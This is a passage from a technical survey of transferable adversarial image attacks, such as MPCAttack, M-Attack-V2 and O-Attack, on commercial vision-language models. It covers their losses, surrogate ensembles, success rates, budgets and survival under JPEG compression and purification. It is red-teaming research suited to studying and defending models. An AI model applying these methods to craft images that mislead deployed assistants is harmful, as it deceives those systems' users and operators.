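Li and colleagues presented MPCAttack at the CVPR conference in 2026. It uses three CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, DINOv2, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. InternVL3 has two roles. Its image encoder supplies features, and its language model writes a description of the source image and one of the target image. A CLIP text encoder embeds each description, and the attack blends the result with CLIP's image embedding. For the target image $x_t$ and its description $c_t$, with $f$ and $g$ as CLIP's image and text encoders, the blend is

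$$z_t^{\mathrm{clip}}=0.6\,f(x_t)+0.4\,g(c_t)$$

The attack scales the features from CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. If $s_t$ is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of the altered picture and the target, and $s_s$ is the same for the unaltered source, the attack minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\omega s_t/\tau)}{\exp(s_t/\tau)+\exp(s_s/\tau)}$$

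with $\omega=2$ and $\tau=0.2$. (The paper prints $\omega$ beside $\tau$ under the similarity, but dividing by it would contradict the paper's description and its parameter tests.) The loss pulls the picture towards the target and pushes it away from the source. Let $p$ be the target's share of the denominator. The pull is then proportional to $2-p$ and the push to $1-p$. At the start, with $s_t=0.2$ and $s_s=1$, the push is about half as strong as the pull. By the time $s_t=0.5$ and $s_s=0.3$, it is about a fifth as strong.

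Joining the vectors gives each encoder a fixed, equal weight, although Li and colleagues describe it as a way to balance the different kinds of encoder adaptively. Because each part has length 1, the similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the similarities of their parts. For example, similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.6, and raising any of them by 0.1 has the same effect on the loss. The balance between target and source does change during the attack.

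### Results and ablations

MPCAttack succeeded on 78% of 1,000 image pairs with GPT-4o, 88% with GPT-5 and 79% with Gemini 2.0, at a budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.5. FOA-Attack reached 64%, 69% and 50% on the same models. On Claude 3.5, MPCAttack succeeded on 8% and FOA-Attack on 7%. Success rates were much lower on Flickr30k photographs, where the judge compared answers with human-written captions. MPCAttack averaged 19% across the same four models, and FOA-Attack averaged 10%.

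MPCAttack also withstands purification better than FOA-Attack. On four open models, DiffPure reduced MPCAttack's average success rate from 63% to 39% and FOA-Attack's from 49% to 17%. Varied surrogates may be the reason, but the test did not include an older attack using the same surrogates.

Removing CLIP weakened MPCAttack more than removing InternVL3 or DINOv2. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that CLIP plays the central role, but removing CLIP took out three of the five surrogates, while removing either of the others took out only one. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 also reduced success, but this changed the patch sizes too. Two of the SigLIP 2 encoders had 16-pixel patches, one had 32-pixel patches and none had 14-pixel patches. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made little difference.

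### Separating the surrogates from the algorithm

MPCAttack changed both the surrogates and the loss, so its lead over older attacks could come from either. Li and colleagues gave M-Attack and FOA-Attack the additional kinds of surrogate and tested them on four open models:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5 | GLM-4.1V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 17.3% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 31.0% | 44.1% |
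| M-Attack, added surrogates | 24.2% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 33.0% | 51.6% |
| FOA-Attack | 20.0% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| FOA-Attack, added surrogates | 32.7% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 42.4% | 58.1% |
| MPCAttack | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 63.3% |

The added surrogates close about two-thirds of the gap between FOA-Attack and MPCAttack. Most of the remaining gap comes from GLM-4.1V, where MPCAttack leads by 16 points. On the other three models, the two attacks are within 5 points of each other. InternVL3-8B is a larger relative of one of the surrogates, which could have inflated the benefit, but M-Attack gained almost as much on LLaVA.

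Zhao and colleagues ran the opposite test. They kept M-Attack-V2 unchanged and varied its surrogates, using 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3:

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack, its own five | 48% | 38% | 49% |
| M-Attack-V2, its own four CLIP encoders | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| M-Attack-V2, those four plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 73% | 75% | 83% |
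| M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack's five | 74% | 62% | 81% |

Adding the two non-CLIP surrogates raised success by 7 to 14 points. When both attacks used MPCAttack's surrogates, M-Attack-V2 scored 24 to 32 points higher than MPCAttack, so the algorithm mattered more than the added surrogates on these target models. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both attacks reached at least 98% with these surrogates, which is too close to 100% for a useful comparison.

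The gain from the added surrogates is less certain than the gain from the algorithm. Elsewhere in the same paper, M-Attack-V2 at its default settings scored from 60% to 69% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna. All three scores with the added models are only slightly above the highest figures for the original four. The last two rows of the table differ only by one LAION CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches. Adding it raised the score on GPT-6.1 Sol by 13 points and changed the other two scores by 1 or 2, so the contribution of a single encoder is unclear.

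Some of M-Attack-V2's lead may come from extra computation, since it uses ten crops per step and MPCAttack uses one. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* gave both attacks the same five surrogates, and MPCAttack averaged about 5 points more than M-Attack-V2. That test used other victim models and ten times as many pairs, so the ranking of the two algorithms seems to depend on the victim models.

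### Whether more models keep helping

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested ensembles of up to 64 image classifiers. With $T$ surrogates, success on unseen classifiers roughly followed

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the victim and the target. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so going from 32 models to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. They used SSA-CWA because the gradients of many models largely cancel under plain averaging, which its search for flat, shared optima avoids.

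Liu and colleagues also prove that the excess loss from using only $T$ surrogates shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The proof assumes the surrogates are independent draws from the population of models the attack is meant to fool. Their classifiers do not strictly meet that condition, and neither would a pool of CLIP encoders with similar training. Adding a thirteenth CLIP encoder may do little to improve transfer to a model whose encoder was trained differently.

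With 12 CLIP encoders and a budget of 16, SSA-CWA made GPT-4o mention the target category in 86% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 73%, averaged over five categories. Li and colleagues had measured 9% and 5% for SSA-CWA in the M-Attack paper. The larger ensemble probably helped, but the tests are very different. Liu and colleagues used only cats, cars, ships, deer and birds as targets, and a description could pass even if it also mentioned the source. GPT-4o mentioned the target in 99% of cases when it was a cat and 52% when it was a car.

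X-Transfer, the universal attack by Huang and colleagues, gained less from each doubling of its pool of CLIP encoders as the pool grew. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, going from 32 encoders to 64 slightly weakened the attack on all four vision-language models tested. The type of encoder also mattered, since perturbations made on convolutional encoders did poorly against vision transformers, but those made on vision transformers did transfer to convolutional encoders.

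*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a similar pattern for vision-language surrogates. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time with Qwen-VL alone, 16% with LLaVA alone and 41% with both. Adding a third model raised the success rate to 43%, and a fourth raised it to 45%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and several vision-language models, and weights each one partly by its patch size.

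### What the extra surrogates cost

Each added surrogate increases the time and memory an attack needs if it uses every surrogate at every step. Using a changing subset avoids much of this increase. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a momentum attack with four classifiers averaged 45.2% success on eight other models and defences, took 5.4 minutes and used 18.4 GB of memory. With only two of the four at each step, it averaged 44.4%, took 3.1 minutes and used 11.2 GB.

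The computation a vision-language surrogate requires depends on how much of the model the attack uses. MPCAttack takes features from InternVL3's image encoder and uses the language model only to write the descriptions, which do not change during the attack. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Computing gradients through a whole vision-language model is slower. The output-loss attack on BLIP-2 took five times as long per picture as an attack on a CLIP encoder alone.

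Li and colleagues found that replacing InternVL3-1B with the 2B version improved transfer but required more computation, though they give no timings. The larger model also generates the descriptions, so the improvement could come from better text as well as from better image features.

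## How much each technique adds at the same perturbation budget

Most papers in this field report success only at a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues also tested five attacks at budgets of 4 and 8, using 100 image pairs and a similarity threshold of 0.3. They repeated four of the attacks on 1,000 pairs at a budget of 16, but their figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at that budget cover only 100 pairs.

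| Victim model and budget | AttackVLM | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 8 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 23% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 16 | 2% | 11% | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 16, 1,000 pairs | 2% | – | 22% | 28% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 8 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 47% | 69% |
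| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 | 1% | 10% | 34% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16, 1,000 pairs | 1% | – | 27% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7, 4 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 24% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7, 8 | 0% | 7% | 9% | 75% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7, 16 | 1% | 26% | 49% | 95% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7, 16, 1,000 pairs | 2% | – | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 16 | 1% | 17% | 31% | 85% | 97% |

SSA-CWA, AnyAttack and M-Attack are separate alternatives to AttackVLM, so the differences between neighbouring columns don't measure successive improvements to one method. Only M-Attack-V2 builds directly on the attack to its left. M-Attack's lead over AttackVLM comes from both random crops and extra encoders, and the earlier ablation on GPT-4o showed that the encoders achieve little without the crops.

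In the October ablation, removing crop averaging from M-Attack-V2 lowered its success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 57%, and removing the auxiliary targets as well lowered it to 49%. M-Attack scored 40%. On GPT-6 Luna, the same changes lowered success from 58% to 44% and then to 32%, compared with 24% for M-Attack. Crop averaging and auxiliary targets therefore account for 19 of the 28 points M-Attack-V2 gained over M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra, and 26 of the 34 on GPT-6 Luna.

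On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, by contrast, most of the gain came from the new encoders and the optimiser. Crop averaging seems to help most when the victim model is hard to fool and no single encoder works well against it.

### Where the budget matters most

At a budget of 4, only M-Attack-V2 reaches 10% on any GPT-6 model, and its best rate there is 20%. Doubling the budget to 8 adds 31 points on GPT-6 Astra, 49 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 41 on Grok 4.7. The next doubling adds less, partly because success rates on Grok and Gemini have little room left to rise. AnyAttack instead gains most of its success between 8 and 16.

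On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 8 does about as well as M-Attack at 16 (44% against 40%). On GPT-6 Luna, it does much better (49% against 24%). A better algorithm can thus make up for halving the budget on these two models, but not on Gemini 3.8 Flash, where M-Attack at 16 reaches 88% and M-Attack-V2 at 8 reaches 69%.

Measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), M-Attack-V2 improves on M-Attack about equally at every budget. At budgets of 4, 8 and 16, its odds are 2.5, 2.5 and 2.1 times M-Attack's on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 3.6, 2.6 and 3.2 times on GPT-6 Astra. The lead in percentage points varies more. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, it is 11 points at a budget of 4, 22 at 8 and 6 at 16. Zhao and colleagues note that the lead is largest at a budget of 8, which is true of the average over five models but mostly reflects the limits of a percentage scale.

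Attacks with the same per-pixel limit can also change an image by different amounts on average. At a budget of 8, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA change each pixel value by 7 to 8 on average, about as much as M-Attack does at 16. At that level of average change, their success rates on GPT-6 Astra are 3% and 2%, compared with 40% for M-Attack. Comparing attacks at the same budget therefore understates M-Attack's advantage at a given average change.

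*One Attack to Fool Them All* includes a budget of 12 and uses a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. These are averages over six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1:

| Attack | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
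| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

O-Attack, the paper's own method, matches the altered picture to the target image and its captions on several late layers of each CLIP encoder. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the attack and penalises perturbations that work on only some of the encoders and views. At a budget of 12, it does nearly as well as MPCAttack at 16. Its 42-point lead over M-Attack at a budget of 16 doesn't come from better surrogates, because both methods use the same three encoders.

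Removing the captions lowered O-Attack's average to 64.2%, and removing the random switching lowered it to 71.2%. A version without the captions, the random switching, or the late layers still reached 59.8%, so about half of O-Attack's lead over M-Attack comes from other differences between the two attacks.

### Older and newer victims

The M-Attack paper includes a similar test from 2025, with the same three budgets and threshold. Li and colleagues measured these rates for M-Attack on the three older models, and Zhao and colleagues measured the rest:

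| Victim model | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 85% |

OpenAI's models became harder to fool, Google's hardly changed, and Anthropic's became much easier.

The GPT-6 models may be more resistant because of how they process images. Extra reasoning is an unlikely cause, since Zhao and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort, and a model that reasons for longer still starts from the same altered visual information. Against GPT-5, M-Attack succeeded on 98% of pictures at low effort and 93% at high effort, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100% and 99%. In the O-Attack paper, raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to high increased O-Attack's success from 64% to 70%.

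Attack success rates seem to change less between recent model releases when one group tests them all the same way. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which presents IAU-FOA, reports that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 45% of 1,000 pairs with GPT-5.5 and on 25–32% with the three GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate fell from 72% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% on Claude Opus 5, and rose from 53% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

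### How firm the gaps are

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 10 points either way for 100 pairs and 3 points for 1,000. The margin for the gap between two attacks is wider, about 14 points if each succeeds half the time on a separate set of 100 pairs. Testing both attacks on the same pairs usually narrows this margin, because some pairs are easier for every attack.

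The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of pairs. Under the same nominal settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison and 68% in the budget test. On GPT-6 Luna, it scored 76% in the main comparison and 58% in the budget test. An 18-point difference would be unusual even between two separate samples of 100 pairs, and both tests appear to use the same pairs. The difference must therefore have other causes, such as the random crops in the attack or variation in the victim model's wording, since the commercial models ran with their default random sampling.

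M-Attack's figures, by contrast, are identical in both tests, including the keyword scores, so Zhao and colleagues probably reused one run. The gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is 20 or 28 points on GPT-6 Astra and 52 or 34 points on GPT-6 Luna, depending on which M-Attack-V2 run is used.

The gap also depends on step size. M-Attack did best on GPT-6 Luna at a step size of 0.5, where it scored 41% and M-Attack-V2 scored 79%. M-Attack-V2 led by at least 32 points on all three GPT-6 models at each of the four step sizes tested, so a poorly chosen step size for M-Attack can't explain the lead.

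The 1,000-pair test gives a more reliable estimate than the 100-pair test. M-Attack-V2 leads M-Attack by 25 points on GPT-6 Astra, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and by 29 points on GPT-6 Luna. Both attacks score lower on GPT-6 Astra than they did with 100 pairs. The original 100 pairs may be easier than average, since M-Attack's score also drops by 16 points on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8 on Grok 4.7.

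### Results from different groups

Developers usually run the rival attacks themselves, and each of the three papers compared below ranks its own method first. Agreement on attacks that a paper's authors did not develop is therefore more informative. The table gives average success on commercial models at a budget of 16, with 1,000 pairs per model:

| Attack | Zhao and colleagues, 5 models, threshold 0.3 | IAU-FOA paper, 6 models, threshold 0.5 | O-Attack paper, 10 models, threshold 0.5 |
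|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 28.0% | 0.6% | at most 2.1% |
| M-Attack | 49.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 52.4% | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 70.2% | 53.7% | 65.5% |
| MPCAttack | – | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| IAU-FOA | – | 75.0% | – |
| O-Attack | – | – | 77.1% |

M-Attack-V2 outperforms FOA-Attack, and FOA-Attack outperforms M-Attack, in all three tests. M-Attack-V2 gains 19 to 29 points over M-Attack, and FOA-Attack gains 3 to 8. The order of MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 is less certain. MPCAttack leads by 5 points in the IAU-FOA paper, where both use the same five surrogates, but trails by 1 point in the O-Attack paper, where each uses its own surrogates.

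The results agree more closely when the victim model is the same. The IAU-FOA, FRA-Attack and O-Attack papers all test GPT-5.4 with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack scored 22%, 23% and 29%, and M-Attack-V2 scored 38%, 38% and 47%. M-Attack-V2 led by 14 to 17 points in all three, even though the papers used different surrogates and the FRA-Attack paper left out the auxiliary targets. This agreement is better evidence for M-Attack-V2 than any single table from its own paper.

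AnyAttack's results are much less consistent. One reason is that its developers released several versions of the trained generator, and the success rate can depend heavily on which one is used. *DarkLLM* (2026) tested two of them on the same commercial models. The version fine-tuned on MS-COCO succeeded on 4–8% of images, and the one fine-tuned on Flickr30k succeeded on 23–47%.

The threshold also makes the results harder to interpret. In the M-Attack paper's test on 1,000 images, AnyAttack's sharp drop in success on GPT-4o happens entirely between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, so a third of the descriptions scored in that range. If the judge scored those descriptions slightly lower, most of AnyAttack's apparent success on the same images would disappear.

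The IAU-FOA paper also tested AdvDiffVLM, which has no pixel budget, with its original settings. The average rate was 15.9%, ranging from 5.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 32.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. This supports the retest by Yao and colleagues over the 0–2% reported in the M-Attack paper.

AdvDiffVLM can beat M-Attack on open models. In the SGHA-Attack paper, Wang and colleagues measured 52% for AdvDiffVLM and 23% for M-Attack on UniDiffuser, an open model from 2023. The paper's tests on open models use a budget of 8, which may have limited M-Attack while allowing AdvDiffVLM to make larger changes.

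### Success after compression and purification

An image often passes through compression or filtering before it reaches a model, and a developer can add a stronger filter as a defence. Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and two strengths of purification with DiffPure. The first column below gives rates on unfiltered images, mostly from the M-Attack paper. All rates are for GPT-4o at a budget of 16:

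| Attack | No filter | JPEG | Light purification | Strong purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 91% | 43% | 4% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |

JPEG compression hardly affects M-Attack or M-Attack-V2 on GPT-4o. M-Attack lost only 4 points on GPT-4o, 3 on Claude 3.7 and 7 on Gemini 2.5, although Zhao and colleagues write that earlier attacks degrade substantially under JPEG. M-Attack-V2 lost more on Gemini, falling from 97% to 82%. AnyAttack dropped from 42% to 5%, but the two figures come from different papers and may involve different versions of its generator.

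The attacks differ more clearly after light purification. M-Attack-V2 still succeeds 72% of the time on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7, compared with 43%, 32% and 10% for M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 averages over many crops, which may produce broader patterns that are harder to remove, but it also makes larger changes on average. After strong purification, no attack exceeds 8% on any of the three models, and the differences are too small to interpret.

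Strong purification may also remove detail that the victim model needs. Zhao and colleagues say this purification comes close to regenerating the image, and they did not test how well the models describe clean images after the same treatment.

The IAU-FOA paper covers milder filters on six newer commercial models. Its rates are averages over 100 pairs per model:

| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
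|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Rounding to 16 levels per colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a trained network | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained network | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

A change of at most 16 can survive rounding to 16 levels, even though the levels are 17 apart, because it can push a pixel to the next level. For example, if the attack raises a pixel from 120 to 136, the filter preserves the whole change, because 120 rounds to 119 and 136 stays at 136.

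A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of the nine in a 3 × 3 square. If an attack raises one value to 136 and its eight neighbours are between 118 and 123, the filter brings it back to about 121. A broad change that raises all nine values survives. The filter reduced M-Attack-V2's success by almost half, about as much as the two trained networks did.

IAU-FOA kept 71% of its unfiltered success rate after the median filter, compared with 54% for M-Attack-V2 and 55% for MPCAttack. Its training on brightness and colour changes may help, but it also started from a higher success rate, and an image that fools a model by a wide margin can be weakened more before it fails. None of these tests included an attacker who knows about the filter and optimises the image against it, so they probably overstate the protection a fixed filter would give.

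### A contest with common rules

A contest can avoid the problem of authors rerunning their rivals' attacks. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. Teams could alter each scene's six camera images and append text to each question. In the final round, half the score came from Dolphins, a model whose identity was hidden from the teams.

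A judge model rated how correct each answer was, from 0 to 100. With $G$ as that rating, $S$ as the average similarity between the original and altered images, and $k$ as the number of added characters, the score for a question was

$$(100-G)\times S\times 0.99^{k}$$

If the answer rated 40, the image similarity was 0.92 and the team added no text, the score was $60\times0.92=55.2$.

The rules penalised dissimilar images but set no limit per pixel. The similarity measure compared representations of the images, so clearly visible changes could incur only a small penalty. The winning team blurred the objects that the questions were about and printed meaningless strings of characters across all six images. In the team's own tests, similarity stayed at 0.92. The runner-up used a pixel attack with momentum and random transformations, at a budget of 32, and added short text to most questions. Despite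 their different methods, the two teams had close final scores of 76.6 and 75.9.

The score of the runner-up's earlier versions rose from 45.9 to 59.7 when the team doubled the budget from 16 to 32. The team also doubled the number of steps from 100 to 200 and added three gradient and image transformations, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The contest was also untargeted, since any sufficiently wrong answer earned points. Its results therefore can't rank the methods compared above at a fixed budget, although its hidden model and shared judge would suit a contest that fixed the budget.

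## Whether the perturbation paints the target into the image

In the M-Attack paper, Li and colleagues argue that their attack transfers because it puts details of the target into the image. They say perturbations from earlier attacks had no clear content, so commercial models ignored or misread them. In its strongest form, this explanation means that a transferable perturbation contains a faint picture of the target, which any capable model, or a person, could recognise.

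Weaker versions of the claim could be true even if the strong version is false. A perturbation might contain shapes from the target that have little effect on the victim model's answer. Shapes that appear when researchers amplify a perturbation might also be invisible at its real strength.

### Patterns that models share and people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain transfer without any visible picture. They define a feature as a number $f(x)$ computed from a picture. With two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation:

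$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.5 and a permitted perturbation can lower it by 0.8. The average under attack is then −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust. Training for accuracy rewards robust and non-robust features equally. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one model also tends to reverse them in the other.

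To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They might alter every dog picture slightly until a classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", and do the same for every other category. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. If it had learned only what people see, it would have classified ordinary dogs as cats and scored close to zero. It scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. The altered pictures must therefore have contained patterns that help identify cats, although people still saw dogs.

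The same experiment links these patterns to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a mislabelled set made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often.

Some adversarial images exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights instead of using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher who deliberately built perturbations that did not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them.

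This theory overlaps with the faint-picture explanation. A non-robust feature is defined by how easily an attacker can reverse it, not by what it looks like, so a faint outline of a cat could be one. The two explanations differ on whether people can see the pattern and whether nearly all models respond to it.

### Uniform noise and vague answers

Li and colleagues observed that in failed attacks, the perturbation values were spread almost evenly across the permitted range, which they take as a sign of missing structure. The victim models' answers in these attacks were also often vague.

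An even spread of values is weak evidence for or against a perturbation containing a picture. Photo editors can stretch a photograph's contrast until every brightness level is about equally common, and the photograph remains recognisable. Shuffling the edited photograph's pixels would destroy the picture without changing the spread.

Nor does the even spread seem to separate failure from success. Values spread evenly between −16 and 16 have an average size of 8 and a root-mean-square size of 9.2. Converted to the same scale, the measurements in the M-Attack paper put M-Attack closer to those values than the attacks it outperforms:

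| Perturbation | Average size | Root-mean-square size | Vague failures, GPT-4o | Vague failures, Claude 3.5 | Vague failures, Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread values | 8.0 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| AttackVLM | 9.2 | 10.5 | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| AnyAttack | 12.2 | 13.3 | 13% | 13% | 76% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 | 21% | 29% | 75% |

The two averages give no reason to think that M-Attack's values are less evenly spread than those of the weaker attacks. They don't rule it out, though, because large changes in the centre and small ones at the edges could produce the same averages.

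The vague answers fit the faint-picture explanation somewhat better. AttackVLM's perturbations show almost no shapes and drew the fewest vague answers, while those of AnyAttack and SSA-CWA show rough shapes and drew more. But AnyAttack and SSA-CWA also change the picture more, which could make it look blurry whatever the perturbation contains. The victim model matters at least as much as the attack, since every attack drew far more vague answers from Gemini 2.0 than from the other two models. Li and colleagues don't report the rate of vague answers for M-Attack's own failures or for unaltered pictures.

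### Target-like shapes in amplified perturbations

Li and colleagues made the perturbations visible by displaying them at five times their real strength, with extra sharpness and colour. M-Attack's perturbations then showed shapes from the target. The small-patch surrogates produced finer detail, and the one with 32-pixel patches produced better overall structure.

Of the four attacks, those that produce clearer shapes succeed more often on GPT-4o. However, researchers who knew the targets judged the clarity from a few displayed examples.

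Zhao and colleagues compared successes and failures of one attack, M-Attack-V2, and saw clearer target-related shapes in the successes. The successes also tended to have neater, more central targets. Such targets may both show up more clearly in the perturbation and transfer more easily, so the visible shapes may not cause the transfer.

Experiments with no source picture to preserve show how shapes can arise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, optimised images to match CLIP's embedding of a sentence about the University of Cambridge. Optimising the pixels directly gave what looked like noise. Adding random noise at each step produced a hint of structure, and also shifting the image randomly made the shapes of buildings visible. Finally, they built the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, which gave a fully recognisable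 picture.

The layers work because a coarse layer sums the gradients of all the pixels it covers. If one coarse value is added to two neighbouring pixels, and each pixel has a gradient of +2, the coarse value has a gradient of +4. A plain gradient step then moves each pixel in proportion to 2 + 4 = 6 instead of 2. If the gradients are +2 and −2, they cancel in the coarse value, and each pixel moves in proportion to only 2. Broad patterns therefore grow three times as fast as alternating ones in this example.

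Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into an image generator. They point out that both recognisable pictures and noise can match a given embedding, so a good match on the surrogate does not show which one the attacker has found. In their ablation, adding random transformations and several CLIP models gave the image some structure, though not a coherent scene. The generated images also tended to spell out the requested content in letters, so even a legible perturbation need not be a picture of the target. They suppressed the lettering by steering away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

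Random shifts resemble M-Attack's random crops, and both kinds of attack use several encoders. This supports a modest version of Li and colleagues' explanation, in which techniques that help transfer also tend to produce target-like shapes. It does not show whether the shapes cause the transfer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan have a little evidence that the perturbation might paint the target into the image. Starting from plain grey, they generated an "apple" using their own classifier, which they had built to resist attacks. Two other classifiers also recognised it, whereas the noisier "apples" generated on those two worked only on the model used to generate them. In another test, GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly described all eight pictures generated on a set of ordinary classifiers. But these tests put no limit on how much the pixels could change, and a clear picture of an apple would be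 expected to transfer.

When a budget limits the perturbation, the evidence is limited to a few examples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a photograph of a sea turtle to match the text "a cannon" and showed it to GPT-4, Bing Copilot, Claude 3 and Gemini Advanced. At a budget of 20, all four still described a turtle. At 30, all but Gemini reported a cannon, and Gemini first did so at 70. In a second example, which altered a photograph of Stephen Hawking to match a Rick Astley music video, the answers also began to change between 20 and 30. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not compare their attack with a noisier one at the same budget, so these examples do not show that recognisable perturbations transfer better.

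### How much of the target fits within the budget

Blending a source pixel $x$ with a target pixel $t$ at opacity $a$ changes the source by $a(t-x)$. To stay within a budget of $\epsilon$, the opacity can be at most

$$a=\frac{\epsilon}{|t-x|}$$

For a source pixel of 100 and a target pixel of 180, a budget of 16 allows a blend of 20%, which raises the pixel to 116. If one pixel is black and the other white, they differ by 255 and the limit is about 6%. The largest difference anywhere in the picture sets the limit for a uniform overlay, so for most pairs of photographs that limit would be close to 6%.

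An attacker can do better by adding a low-contrast copy of the target instead of blending. This maps the target's blackest values to $-\epsilon$ and its whitest to $+\epsilon$, a range of $2\epsilon$ out of 255:

| Budget | Blend where pixels differ by 80 | Blend where pixels differ by 255 | Contrast of an added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 10% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 20% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
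| 30 | 38% | 11.8% | 23.5% |

A copy of the target at 12.5% contrast would be easy to see on a plain wall but hard to make out in foliage or a crowd. A perturbation with a budget of 16 could therefore contain a recognisable picture, especially on a smooth source image.

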